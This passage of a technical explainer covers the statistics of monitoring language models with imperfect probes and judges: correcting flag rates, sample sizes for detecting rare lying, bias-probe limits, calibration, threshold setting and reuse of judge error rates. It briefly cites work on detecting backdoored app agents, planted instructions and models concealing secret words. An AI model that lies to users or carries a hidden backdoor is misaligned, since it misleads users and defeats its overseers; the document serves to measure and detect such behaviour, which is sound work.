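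The formula works for any yes-or-no classifier. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines its use with language models that grade other models' answers. Pinterest uses a language model to label samples of the content users see and measure how much of it breaks the rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and shows why false positives matter most there. If 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false and the measured rate is nearly twice the true rate. If the model instead missed a tenth of the violations, the measured rate would be only a tenth too low. The team therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives. It normally reports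 the uncorrected rate, and applies the correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

### How much precision does an imperfect probe lose?

The corrected estimate is right on average, but it is noisier than an estimate from a perfect probe. The probe flags each input with probability q. In m independent inputs the number of flags has variance mq(1 − q), so the observed flag rate has variance q(1 − q)/m. Subtracting the known false positive rate doesn't change the variance, and dividing by γ divides it by γ²:

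Var(p̂) = q(1 − q)/(mγ²).

For the HIV survey, this gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points on an estimate of 2.4%, even assuming the error rates are known exactly.

A perfect probe has γ = 1 and q = p, so its variance is p(1 − p)/m. To be equally precise, an imperfect probe needs more inputs by a factor of

q(1 − q)/(γ²p(1 − p)) = 1/φ²,

where φ is the correlation between the probe's verdict and the true label. To see why, start with the covariance, which is the share of inputs that are flagged lies minus the share that chance alone would produce: α₁p − qp. Substituting for q turns this into γp(1 − p). Squaring it and dividing by the two variances, p(1 − p) and q(1 − q), leaves φ² = γ²p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q)). *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), a study of how language models explain their own answers, derives the same correlation from the true and false positive rates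 and the ratio of the classes. Machine-learning papers often call it the Matthews correlation coefficient.

A common shortcut is to multiply the sample size by 1/γ², which ignores the base rate. The table compares this factor with the true one for a sensitive probe (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95) and a strict probe (sensitivity 0.50, specificity 0.999).

| | Sensitive probe (γ = 0.85) | Strict probe (γ = 0.499) |
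|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, 1/γ² | 1.38 | 4.0 |
| 1/φ² at p = 50% | 1.38 | 3.0 |
| 1/φ² at p = 10% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 1/φ² at p = 1% | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| 1/φ² at p = 0.1% | 67 | 6.0 |

The shortcut works for the sensitive probe when half the inputs have the concept, but at a base rate of 1% its estimate is too low by a factor of more than five. Measuring that base rate to within half a percentage point (with 95% confidence) would take about 1,500 inputs with a perfect probe. It takes about 11,700 with the sensitive probe, while the shortcut gives 2,100.

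This is because the number of false flags also varies by chance. At p = 1%, the sensitive probe raises about 495 false flags per 10,000 inputs, and their random variation makes the 90 correct flags harder to detect. When p is very small, the factor is roughly α₀(1 − α₀)/(γ²p), so it grows tenfold each time the concept becomes ten times rarer.

Medical surveys also need larger samples when their tests are imperfect. *Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys* considers a questionnaire with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.86 each and a base rate of 2.7%. The questionnaire flags 15.9% of people. It needs a sample 9.9 times as large as a perfect questionnaire would, whereas the shortcut gives a factor of only 1.9.

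### Is the concept there at all?

Sometimes a tester only needs to know whether a concept ever occurs, for example whether a new model ever lies to users in ordinary conversation. No sample can prove that it never does. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* addresses the same problem in animal disease, and explains that certainty would take a perfect test on every individual. Without that, one has to assume a base rate and calculate how likely a sample is to miss the infection. The tester therefore has to choose the lowest base rate worth detecting.

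Suppose the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the concept is absent and wants a detection power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the concept when p is 1%. With no lies, the expected flag rate is q₀ = 1 − α₀. With 1% lies, it is q₁ = γp + (1 − α₀), so the two rates differ by γp.

The observed flag rate varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/m). To limit false alarms to 5%, the alarm level has to be 1.645 standard deviations above q₀. To detect the concept 80% of the time, q₁ has to be another 0.842 standard deviations above the alarm level. Both conditions hold if the gap γp is at least as large as the two distances together, which gives

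m = [(1.645·√(q₀(1 − q₀)) + 0.842·√(q₁(1 − q₁)))/(γp)]².

For the sensitive probe, q₀ is 0.05 and q₁ is 0.0585. The numerator is 0.3585 + 0.1975 = 0.556, and dividing by 0.0085 gives 65.4. Squaring that gives about 4,280 inputs, and using exact binomial probabilities raises this by only about 2%. In 4,300 inputs, the probe raises 215 flags on average if there are no lies and 252 if 1% of the replies are lies. The tester reports lying if there are about 240 flags or more.

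A perfect probe needs 161 inputs, because one flag is enough to show that lies occur and the chance that 161 inputs include no lie is 0.99^161 = 0.198. The sensitive probe needs about 27 times as many, far more than the factor of 7.7 in the table. The factor 1/φ² applies to measuring a base rate, where even a perfect probe has sampling noise. In a test against p = 0, a perfect probe has no noise when the concept is absent.

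For the strict probe, q₀ is 0.001 and q₁ is 0.00599, and the formula gives 549 inputs, which is too few. The normal approximation treats the number of flags as a bell curve, but with 549 inputs and no lies the probe raises 0.55 flags on average, so the count is nearly always 0, 1 or 2. The formula puts the alarm level at 1.8 flags, which in practice means two. The chance of two or more false flags is 10.5%, twice what the tester accepts. Requiring three flags brings that chance within the tester's limit but lowers the power to 64%.

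The exact calculation adds up binomial probabilities. With 714 inputs and an alarm at three or more flags, the chance of a false alarm is 3.6% and the power is 80%. A larger sample can reduce the power. With 850 inputs, three or more flags would occur by chance more than 5% of the time, so the threshold has to rise to four, and the power falls to about 75%. The approximation is reliable when the probe is likely to raise dozens of flags under either hypothesis. Exact probabilities are better when only a handful are expected.

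The strict probe therefore needs about a sixth as many inputs as the sensitive one, although it misses half of the lies and has a much lower γ. The two could almost be the same probe at different thresholds, since their error rates correspond to AUROCs of 0.981 (sensitive) and 0.986 (strict) if scores are normally distributed with equal spread. A threshold that maximises γ is a poor choice for detecting a rare concept.

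The same pattern appears in surveys for neglected tropical diseases. *Two-stage lot quality assurance sampling framework for monitoring and evaluation* describes a survey used to decide whether prevalence is above or below 2%. With five clusters (groups such as villages) and a test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the survey needs about 1,300 people per cluster. Raising the specificity to 99.9% reduces that to 400, while improving the sensitivity has much less effect.

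When most flags are false, the number of inputs needed grows roughly as 1/p², because the gap between the two flag rates shrinks in proportion to p and the sample size is inversely proportional to the square of that gap. Lowering the base rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of inputs needed to about 409,000 for the sensitive probe, nearly a hundred times as many, and to 1,609 for a perfect probe, ten times as many.

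A flag count too low to raise an alarm doesn't show that the concept is rarer than 1%. To support that claim, the count must be clearly below what a 1% base rate would produce. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on a tapeworm disease, gives a formula for the highest number of positives that still supports such a claim. If R is the observed number of flags, R + 1.645√R must be below the number expected at a 1% base rate, which is 252 here. In 4,300 inputs, at most 226 flags would support the claim with 95% confidence. A count from 227 to 239 would neither raise an alarm nor support the claim.

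### When does a weak probe mean that nothing is there?

Detecting a concept by counting the inputs a probe flags requires knowing the probe's error rates. Researchers must first find out whether the model's activations contain the concept in a form a probe can detect. If a trained probe does no better than chance on new texts, the activations may not contain the concept in that form, or the test may have used too few texts to show that they do.

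*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) develops a theory of this problem for social bias. A typical bias probe predicts from the activations which demographic group a text mentions. The paper describes an auditor who tests the same model on three sets of sentences. The AUROC is 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", 0.70 on a realistic collection in which about 70% of sentences mention no gender, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even fewer mentions.

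In Hai and Li's model, every text has one of two labels, such as male or female, in equal numbers. A share r of the texts, which they call the purity, is marked, meaning that these texts contain a word such as "man" or "woman". The other texts are neutral, and their labels are random. The purity differs from the base rate p, because half the texts have each label whatever the purity is. The activations of marked texts form two normally distributed clusters with the same spread, and their centers are s standard deviations apart along the best direction. The neutral texts form a third cluster halfway between them.

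The AUROC follows from drawing one text with each label:

- Both are marked with probability r². Their average scores are s apart, and the probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2), as in the normal model used earlier.
- Exactly one is marked with probability 2r(1 − r). The distance is s/2, and the probability of a correct ranking is Φ(s/(2√2)).
- Neither is marked with probability (1 − r)², and the ranking is a coin toss.

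Adding these up gives the purity law:

highest AUROC = r²Φ(s/√2) + 2r(1 − r)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − r)²/2.

If the marked clusters are far apart, both Φ terms are close to 1 and the law simplifies to ½ + r(2 − r)/2. With 30% of texts marked, the AUROC can't exceed 0.755, however clearly the model represents gender. Hai and Li prove that, under these assumptions, nonlinear probes can't exceed the limit either. The labels of neutral texts are random, so no method can recover them.

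#### How many held-out texts are enough?

If the scores have nothing to do with the labels, the AUROC on n held-out texts averages 0.5, and with equal classes its variance is very close to 1/(3n). This holds for any continuous distribution of scores, since only their order matters. The same two distances as before then give the condition for detection with 5% false alarms and 80% power:

AUROC − 0.5 ≥ (1.645 + 0.842)/√(3n), or n ≥ 6.18/(3(AUROC − 0.5)²).

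Detecting an AUROC of 0.55 requires n = 6.18/(3 × 0.0025), or about 820 held-out texts. Detecting 0.70 requires 6.18/(3 × 0.04), or about 52. With a hundred sentences, the auditor would detect a true AUROC of 0.55 only about 22% of the time, so finding nothing would be very weak evidence about the model.

Combining the budget with the purity law shows how quickly neutral text raises the cost, even when the marked clusters are far apart.

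| Share of texts marked | Highest AUROC | Held-out texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.755 | about 32 |
| 10% | 0.595 | about 230 |
| 5% | 0.549 | about 870 |
| 1% | 0.510 | about 20,800 |

Hai and Li also solve the condition for the lowest purity detectable with n texts. When the signal is weak, this threshold is about 2.05 × (1.645 + 0.842)/(s√n). With s = 1 and 1,000 held-out texts, about 16% of the texts must be marked. Once the separation s is above about 6, increasing it further hardly helps. The threshold then depends almost entirely on n, and is between 8% and 9% for 300 texts.

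Under their reporting rule, the auditor first chooses the smallest separation of interest, counts the marked texts and calculates the required n. If the collection is smaller than that, the auditor should report "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". If it is large enough and the probe still finds nothing, the auditor can report that there is no linear signal of the chosen size at that purity. The rule also makes sense for flag counts, because with 500 inputs the sensitive probe would detect a base rate of 1% only about one time in five.

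#### Tests on six models

Hai and Li tested the theory for gender, race, religion and age on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They inserted pairs of markers, such as "young employee" and "elderly employee", into sentences about professions, traits and activities. This produced 680 marked sentences for each dimension. Another 680 used words such as "person" in place of the markers and received random labels. The probes were logistic regressions on activations from the middle layer, averaged over tokens.

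On marked sentences alone, the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and dimension. The estimated separations ranged from 8 to 40, but these differences don't appear in the AUROC, which is already above 0.997 at s = 4. With 30% of 300 texts marked, the AUROCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. All 24 were clearly better than chance but below the predicted limit of about 0.755. Hai and Li attribute the shortfall to the small number of training texts.

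They then predicted the AUROC at nine levels of purity, using only the separation measured on marked sentences. The average error was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst. This agreement is weaker evidence than the small errors suggest, because at the separations they measured, the prediction is practically ½ + r(2 − r)/2 for every model. They had also randomised the neutral labels, which made one of the main assumptions true by construction. The experiment does show that probes trained on a few hundred texts come close to the theoretical limit.

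The measured separations also depend on the sentences being artificial. When a language model paraphrased the sentences into more natural text, the AUROC stayed between 0.984 and 1.000, but the separation fell by roughly half. For gender in Qwen, it fell from 8.3 to 2.8.

Nonlinear probes did worse than linear ones. Across 72 settings, the median AUROC was 0.015 lower for small neural networks and 0.068 lower for a kernel method (a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries). The linear probes detected a signal in 69 settings, the neural networks in 53 and the kernel method in 46.

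According to the theory, a linear probe can also fail when the activations lie on a curved surface, because it depends on the straight-line distance between clusters. On a sphere, for example, two clusters can be far apart along the surface, but the straight line between them is never longer than the diameter. Hai and Li confirmed the effect on artificial spheres, but their estimates of curvature are too imprecise to show how much the effect matters in language models.

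The budgets are minimums because they assume the auditor already has the best possible probe. In simulations with a known separation, trained probes reached 50% power only at purities 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold. The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts, so a trained probe would need roughly four to six times as many texts to reach the same power at a fixed purity.

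Real text also violates the assumption that neutral sentences carry no information about the label. Hai and Li applied gender probes trained only on marked sentences to neutral sentences about stereotypically male or female jobs. The probes predicted the stereotype with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87. When a collection's labels follow such stereotypes, neutral sentences add to the signal, so counting only marked texts underestimates it. When Hai and Li made the labels partly follow the stereotypes, the AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.69 even with very few marked texts, where the purity law predicts about 0.5.

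Detecting "bias" in these tests also doesn't show that a model treats people unfairly, because a model's activations have to distinguish "man" from "woman" for it to process text correctly. Hai and Li acknowledge that they measure representations and leave the link to harmful behaviour open.

### Why correlated inputs count for less

These sample sizes assume independent inputs. Ten replies to the same prompt are not independent, because something in the prompt that triggers a false flag will probably do so in several of them. The later replies therefore add little information.

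Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard adjustment, which was developed for populations such as cattle in herds. Suppose there are b inputs in each group, and the flags of any two inputs from the same group have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the group's total is then bq(1 − q) from the single inputs, plus b(b − 1)ρq(1 − q) from the pairs. Compared with independent inputs, the variance is larger by the design effect

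D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ,

and m inputs are worth only m/D independent ones.

Suppose a tester collects 4,300 replies, ten to each of 430 prompts, with ρ = 0.2. Then D is 2.8, and the replies are worth about 1,540 independent ones. The sensitive probe would need about 12,000 replies to detect a base rate of 1%. Sampling more replies per prompt soon stops helping, because the replies to one prompt can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent replies, which is five in this case. Adding new prompts usually helps more.

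Unequal group sizes increase the design effect further. Stevenson's formula accounts for this by replacing b with the average group size times (1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average. If conversations average ten replies with a CV of 1, the design effect at ρ = 0.2 rises from 2.8 to 4.8. The earlier depression survey plan includes both corrections, so its sample size is proportional to Dq(1 − q)/γ².

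Repeated measurements add almost no information when they are very highly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examines a language model classifying the same item ten times. At a correlation of 0.90, a majority vote over the ten answers was hardly more accurate than a single answer. This agrees with the formula, which gives a D of 9.1, so ten answers provide as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

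Ignoring correlation also produces false discoveries. Hai and Li used cross-validation, in which each text is scored by a probe trained on the others, and repeated it with five random splits of the same texts. To check their test, they ran this procedure on pure noise. Treating the five results as independent gave false alarms in 22% to 37% of cases instead of 5%. Even without that mistake, the rate was 7% to 11%, because the probes in cross-validation share training texts. They therefore assumed a standard deviation 1.4 times as large, which brought false alarms below 5%. This roughly doubles the number of texts needed (1.4² = 1.96), to about 1,620 for an AUROC of 0.55 and about 101 for an AUROC of 0.70. The original numbers apply when testing on a single held-out set.

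Unequal weights reduce the effective number of inputs in a similar way. Pinterest's system oversamples content that looks risky, then weights each item to correct for the oversampling. Dobi and colleagues track the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 900 items have a weight of 1 and 100 items have a weight of 10, the effective sample size is about 331, although the sample contains 1,000 items. Oversampling can still help with a rare concept because it finds more real cases. Pinterest recommends increasing it only until the sample contains enough violations, while keeping the effective sample size above the minimum for the required precision.

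## How is a probe calibrated against labelled examples?

The sample sizes so far were based on assumed values for the probe's sensitivity and specificity. Error-rate calibration estimates these values from labelled examples at a fixed threshold. "Calibration" can also mean score calibration, which adjusts the scores so that they work as probabilities. For example, 80% of the replies with a calibrated score of 0.8 are lies. An alarm only compares scores with a threshold, so it needs good error rates but not calibrated scores. Calibrated scores matter when someone has to assess a single reply, for example by multiplying the chance that it is a lie by the harm the lie would do.

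### From scores to probabilities

Researchers check score calibration by sorting labelled replies into groups by score and comparing each group's average score with its share of lies. Plotting the shares against the scores gives a reliability curve, which follows the diagonal if calibration is perfect. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and share, weighted by the number of replies in each group.

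Suppose a probe gives only four different scores. The table shows a test on 500 lies and 500 honest replies, followed by a test on the same lies and 4,500 honest replies of the same kind.

| Score | Lies | Honest (of 500) | Share of lies | Honest (of 4,500) | Share of lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 16 | 384 | 4% | 3,456 | 0.5% |
| 0.20 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 720 | 2.7% |
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 180 | 31% |
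| 0.96 | 384 | 16 | 96% | 144 | 73% |

In the first test, the scores match the shares exactly, so the ECE is 0. In the second, only 10% of the replies are lies, and only 31% of those that score 0.80 are lies. The AUROC is 0.95 in both tests (counting ties as half), because the extra honest replies rank against the lies just as the old ones did. A probe can therefore rank replies well and still be badly calibrated. The ECE in the second test is only 0.10, even though the gap is 0.49 for replies that score 0.80, because 69% of the replies score 0.04, where the gap is less than 0.04.

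The error is easy to correct if the new base rate is known. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 when lies and honest replies are equally common. With nine honest replies for every lie, the odds are nine times lower, or 4 to 9, which means a 31% chance of a lie. For a logistic probe, the correction is to subtract log 9 = 2.2 from the constant b. At a base rate of 1%, the same score would mean a 3.9% chance of a lie.

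Scores can also be wrong even when the base rate hasn't changed. A probe with thousands of weights can separate a small training set completely, and logistic regression then pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1, even for new texts that the probe gets wrong. Platt scaling corrects this by fitting a second logistic regression on held-out labelled texts. It replaces σ(s) with σ(a·s + c) and fits only a and c. With a = 0.5 and c = 0, an output of 0.98 becomes 0.875. Temperature scaling leaves out c, so it can correct overconfidence but can't shift all the scores up or down.

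Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never decreases. Suppose six held-out replies, from lowest score to highest, are honest, honest, lie, honest, lie and lie. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the fitted probabilities of a lie are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Isotonic regression can fit curves that Platt scaling can't, but in this example it assigns probabilities of 0 and 1 based on only two replies each.

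When the slope a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the replies in the same order and so leaves the AUROC unchanged. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applies these methods to the confidence that language models state in words, and reports a positive slope in all 22 combinations of model and task.

Miscalibration varies widely among linear probes. The medical question-answering study *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* reports an average ECE of 0.341 over 16 combinations of model and language style, even though the probes ranked correct statements above incorrect ones. Platt scaling reduced the average to 0.135, but isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small sample. Even after Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations stayed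 above 0.05, the usual limit for good calibration. For one model, the threshold that maximises γ ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style, so a threshold chosen on one style could be useless on another.

On the other hand, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports ECEs of at most 0.010 for two types of probe on four kinds of text, including news and Reddit posts. The analysis was small, but it shows that linear probes can be well calibrated.

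A low ECE also doesn't show that a score is useful. If 10% of replies are lies, a probe that gives every reply a score of 0.10 has an ECE of 0, but its scores don't separate the lies from the other replies. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) compares several ways to measure the confidence of activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Calibrating on the labels from a random half of the samples brought the ECE of almost every measure close to zero on the other half, including the least informative measures.

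### Making the labels

Both kinds of calibration depend on labelled texts, which are laborious to make for an abstract concept. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. To define each concept first, team members independently labelled trial texts using a draft definition and their own intuition, then added to the definition any features they had relied on but not written down. After two or three rounds, they had defined envy as resentment or discontent over another person's perceived advantage, which the envious person lacks and wants.

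The team then selected 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from old books as templates. For each template they used, GPT-4o wrote one text with the concept and one without it, both imitating the template's sentence structure. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. The shared structure is meant to stop a probe from relying on grammar to tell the two texts apart. The team also dropped pairs containing words such as "ambition" or "aspire".

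GPT-4o didn't always produce what the prompt asked for, so the team had it relabel every text in a separate step and kept only the pairs with one text of each label. This left 8,296 texts for "investigation", 10,270 for "democracy", 11,854 for "ambition" and 15,350 for "envy". Half the texts in each set therefore have the concept, so any probabilities fitted on them assume a base rate of 50%.

To check GPT-4o's labels, four people labelled 397 texts for ambition and 500 for envy. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.75 for both concepts. GPT-4o matched their majority label on 98% of the ambition texts and 93% of the envy texts. One person labelled texts for investigation and democracy, and GPT-4o matched 92% of those labels. These figures may overstate GPT-4o's accuracy, because the team had removed the ambition and envy texts on which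 people disagreed most and had revised the labelling prompt until GPT-4o passed 90% on the hand-labelled texts.

The best probes for ambition reached about 92% accuracy on Llama-3-8B, but a probe on the average of the raw word vectors, before the model had processed them, reached 87%. The two classes must therefore differ considerably in vocabulary, despite the matching grammar. Abdelwahab and colleagues warn that subtle patterns may still reveal the label, and that all the texts, including the test set, come from the same generator.

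### Why one labelled set is not enough

Someone building a probe needs labelled texts to fit the weights, choose the layer, set the threshold and estimate the error rates. Reusing the same texts for two of these steps makes the probe look better than it is, because each step selects whatever happened to work on those texts.

If a probe with no information is tested on 50 lies and 50 honest replies, and the builder picks the threshold with the highest γ on these texts, that γ will average about 0.12, although the true value is 0 at every threshold. Choosing the layer that scores highest also inflates the estimate. If ten layers all have a true sensitivity of 0.80 and the builder measures each on 100 lies, the best layer would appear to have a sensitivity of about 0.86, assuming independent errors. In practice, the inflation is smaller because every layer processes the same texts, but it doesn't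 disappear.

If the false positive rate has to stay within a limit, the threshold also needs to be set on different texts from those used to choose the layer. The chosen layer scored best partly because it separated those texts unusually well, so a threshold set on them will be too low and will produce more false alarms on new texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues used 70% of their texts for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. A monitor with a strict limit needs a fourth set for its threshold.

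*IDEA* (2026), which studies how to detect backdoors (hidden triggers trained into a model) in agents that operate apps, uses a stricter procedure. It divides the harmless data by app, so that no app appears in two sets, and reserves part of the calibration data only for setting the final threshold. To limit false positives to 5%, it ranks the n harmless scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score with rank 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. A new harmless score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the existing ones. With 19 harmless scores, the threshold is therefore the highest score, and a new one exceeds it at most one time in 20.

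Nineteen harmless inputs are enough to guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5% on average over many repetitions of the calibration, but a single unlucky calibration can be much worse. Gao's stricter standard guards against this and needs 59 harmless inputs for the same limit. For a 10% limit, it needs 29. One of the test settings had only 23 independent harmless inputs, so no threshold could meet the standard there.

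Neither guarantee holds if the calibration texts differ from the texts the probe is later used on. In Gao's test with planted instructions, the false positive rate was estimated from the calibration data to be below 8.92% with 95% confidence, but on the test data it was 18.67% (14 of 75). A result that bad would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

A random split can hide this problem because related texts end up on both sides. The models in the activation oracle study had 20 secret words to conceal. Calibrating on ten words and testing on the other ten was harder than splitting the samples at random, because some words are harder to detect than others. Splitting by word gives a better estimate of how well the calibration will work on a new word.

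### The price of estimated error rates

With the error rates in hand, one can correct a flag rate as before. But each rate is now an estimate with an error of its own:

p̂ = (q̂ − (1 − α̂₀))/(α̂₁ + α̂₀ − 1).

The effect of a small error δ depends on which estimate contains it. If the flag rate q̂ is too high by δ, the base rate comes out too high by δ/γ. If the specificity is too high by δ, the formula subtracts too few false flags, which adds δ/γ to the base rate, but it also divides by a larger γ, which takes away pδ/γ. The base rate therefore comes out too high by (1 − p)δ/γ. If the sensitivity is too high by δ, only the denominator changes, and the base rate comes out too low by pδ/γ.

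Each of the three estimates is a proportion, and a proportion x measured on n texts has variance x(1 − x)/n. They come from different texts, so their errors are independent and the variances add up once each has been multiplied by the square of its effect:

Var(p̂) = [q(1 − q)/m + (1 − p)²α₀(1 − α₀)/n₀ + p²α₁(1 − α₁)/n₁]/γ².

Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs, n₀ the number of labelled honest replies and n₁ the number of labelled lies. The formula comes from the medical literature, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it for language models that grade answers.

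More unlabelled inputs shrink only the first term. For the sensitive probe of the previous section (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95) and a base rate of 1%, the standard error in percentage points is:

| Unlabelled inputs | Error rates known exactly | Error rates from 200 honest replies and 200 lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 1.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 1.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 1.80 |

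The standard error stays near 1.8 points, nearly twice the base rate, no matter how many unlabelled inputs are added. Almost all of it comes from estimating the specificity: 0.99 × √(0.95 × 0.05/200)/0.85 = 0.018. In the earlier calculation, measuring this base rate to within half a point required about 11,700 inputs. When the error rates are estimated, the same precision requires about 9,900 labelled honest replies, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. Labelling about 1,500 random inputs would give the same precision without the probe.

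The test for whether lies occur at all has the same weakness. If 1% of 4,300 replies are lies, they add about 37 flags to the 215 expected from false positives alone. But if the 5% false positive rate was estimated from 200 honest replies, its standard error is 1.5 percentage points, or about 66 flags. An alarm at 240 flags could therefore easily occur when the model never lies and the probe's false positive rate is 6%.

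Honest replies are the better place to spend labels when lies are rare. Minimising the variance for a fixed total n₀ + n₁ gives

n₀/n₁ = (1 − p)√(α₀(1 − α₀)) / (p√(α₁(1 − α₁))),

which is 72 labelled honest replies for each labelled lie in this example. At a base rate of 50%, it would be about three for every four lies. The best division depends on quantities one doesn't know in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten examples of each class first and using them to plan the rest.

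A strict probe makes estimation easier, but it may produce no false positives on the labelled examples. At a specificity of 0.999, 200 honest replies will most likely produce none. The estimated specificity is then exactly 1 and the formula gives it zero uncertainty, although a probe with a false positive rate as high as 1.5% would still produce no false positives 5% of the time. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one correct and one wrong verdict to each class before computing the interval, so 200 honest replies with no false positives give an estimated specificity of 201/202, or 0.995.

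### What happened with language-model judges

Recent tests of this correction used such language-model judges rather than probes. The algebra also applies to probes, because it uses only a yes-or-no verdict and its two error rates. The size and variability of those rates must be measured again for a probe.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when γ is small. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge model read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one, which was known from the answer key. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a γ of only 0.09 for Gemma's answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 77%. The correction, with error rates estimated on Gemma's own answers, gave a 95% interval from 0% to 100%. The judge's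 uncorrected estimate was 70%, only seven points too low.

A low γ also makes it risky to reuse a calibration. Labels are expensive, and it is tempting to estimate a judge's error rates on one model and apply them to the next. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the verdict depends only on whether the answer is really correct. The share of correct answers may then change freely, but the error rates may not. If they do change, by Δα₁ and Δα₀, the estimate is off by

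(pΔα₁ − (1 − p)Δα₀)/γ,

where γ is the value from the old calibration. For a rare concept, the specificity dominates again. If the sensitive probe's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.93 on a new model, a true base rate of 1% comes out as 3.3%, and no amount of data will reduce the error.

In the biology test, Fiedler applied the error rates from Qwen's answers to both models. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected estimate put it 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The whole interval was on the wrong side of zero. The judge's γ clearly differed between the two models, which was a warning sign. On mathematics questions, the difference in γ was compatible with zero, but the correction still turned a true gap of 0.3 points in Gemma's favour into 8.9 points against it. Fiedler recommends reporting γ for each model and the difference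 between them as warning signs, not as proof that reuse is safe. This check requires labelled answers from every model, which reduces the saving from reusing error rates.

A probe uses the activations of one particular model and can't simply be applied to another. Developers therefore have to consider whether a probe can be reused when they update the original model, or when that model processes other models' transcripts, as in the AgentDecept experiment.

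Other estimators work better with a weak judge. Prediction-powered inference starts from the share of positives in a labelled random sample and adjusts it by the difference in flag rate between the unlabelled and labelled inputs. Fiedler used a version that gives the adjustment less weight the worse the judge is, so with a useless judge the estimate is just the share of positives in the labelled sample. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction in large samples. However, its labelled inputs have to come from the population being measured, while the correction can use lies and honest replies collected elsewhere. Prediction-powered inference gave Fiedler much better results for biology, but it still exaggerated Gemma's lead, which it estimated at 15 points.

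In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) fit the base rate and both error rates together, but restrict each error rate to a range that the labelled data make plausible. This adds some bias but reduces variance. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all inputs alike. Fitting separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence improved on the strongest alternative by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few labels.

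The correction is no help when a classifier flags nothing, because the corrected estimate is then zero or negative whatever the specificity is. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an ordering assistant for a coffee brand, with an automatic check that was supposed to fail bad conversations. The check failed none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. It missed these defects because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and never used the judge's notes. In a later set of 220 conversations, those notes recorded a suspected bug in 125.

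Zero flags can still put an upper limit on the base rate if the classifier's sensitivity is known. If the classifier flags none of 100 inputs, the flag rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. The base rate is then below about 3.3% if the sensitivity is 0.90, and below 15% if it is 0.20. If the sensitivity could be zero, the result puts no upper limit on the base rate. Only running the classifier on known positives can rule that out, so it is worth labelling some lies even though the variance formula assigns them so little weight.

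### When the reference labels are wrong

All of this treats the reference labels as the truth. Let e be the share of real lies among the replies labelled honest, and f the share of honest replies among those labelled lies. If the probe's errors are unrelated to the labelling errors, its measured false positive rate is too high by eγ, because it correctly flags some of the hidden lies. The measured γ shrinks to γ(1 − e − f). Putting both into the correction gives an estimate that settles, with unlimited data, at

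(p − e)/(1 − e − f).

With e = 2% and f = 10%, a true base rate of 1% is estimated as −1.1%. The formula no longer includes the probe's accuracy, so a better probe wouldn't help. Like the look-alikes described earlier, hidden lies among the honest examples also raise any threshold that has to meet a false positive limit, so the probe catches fewer lies.

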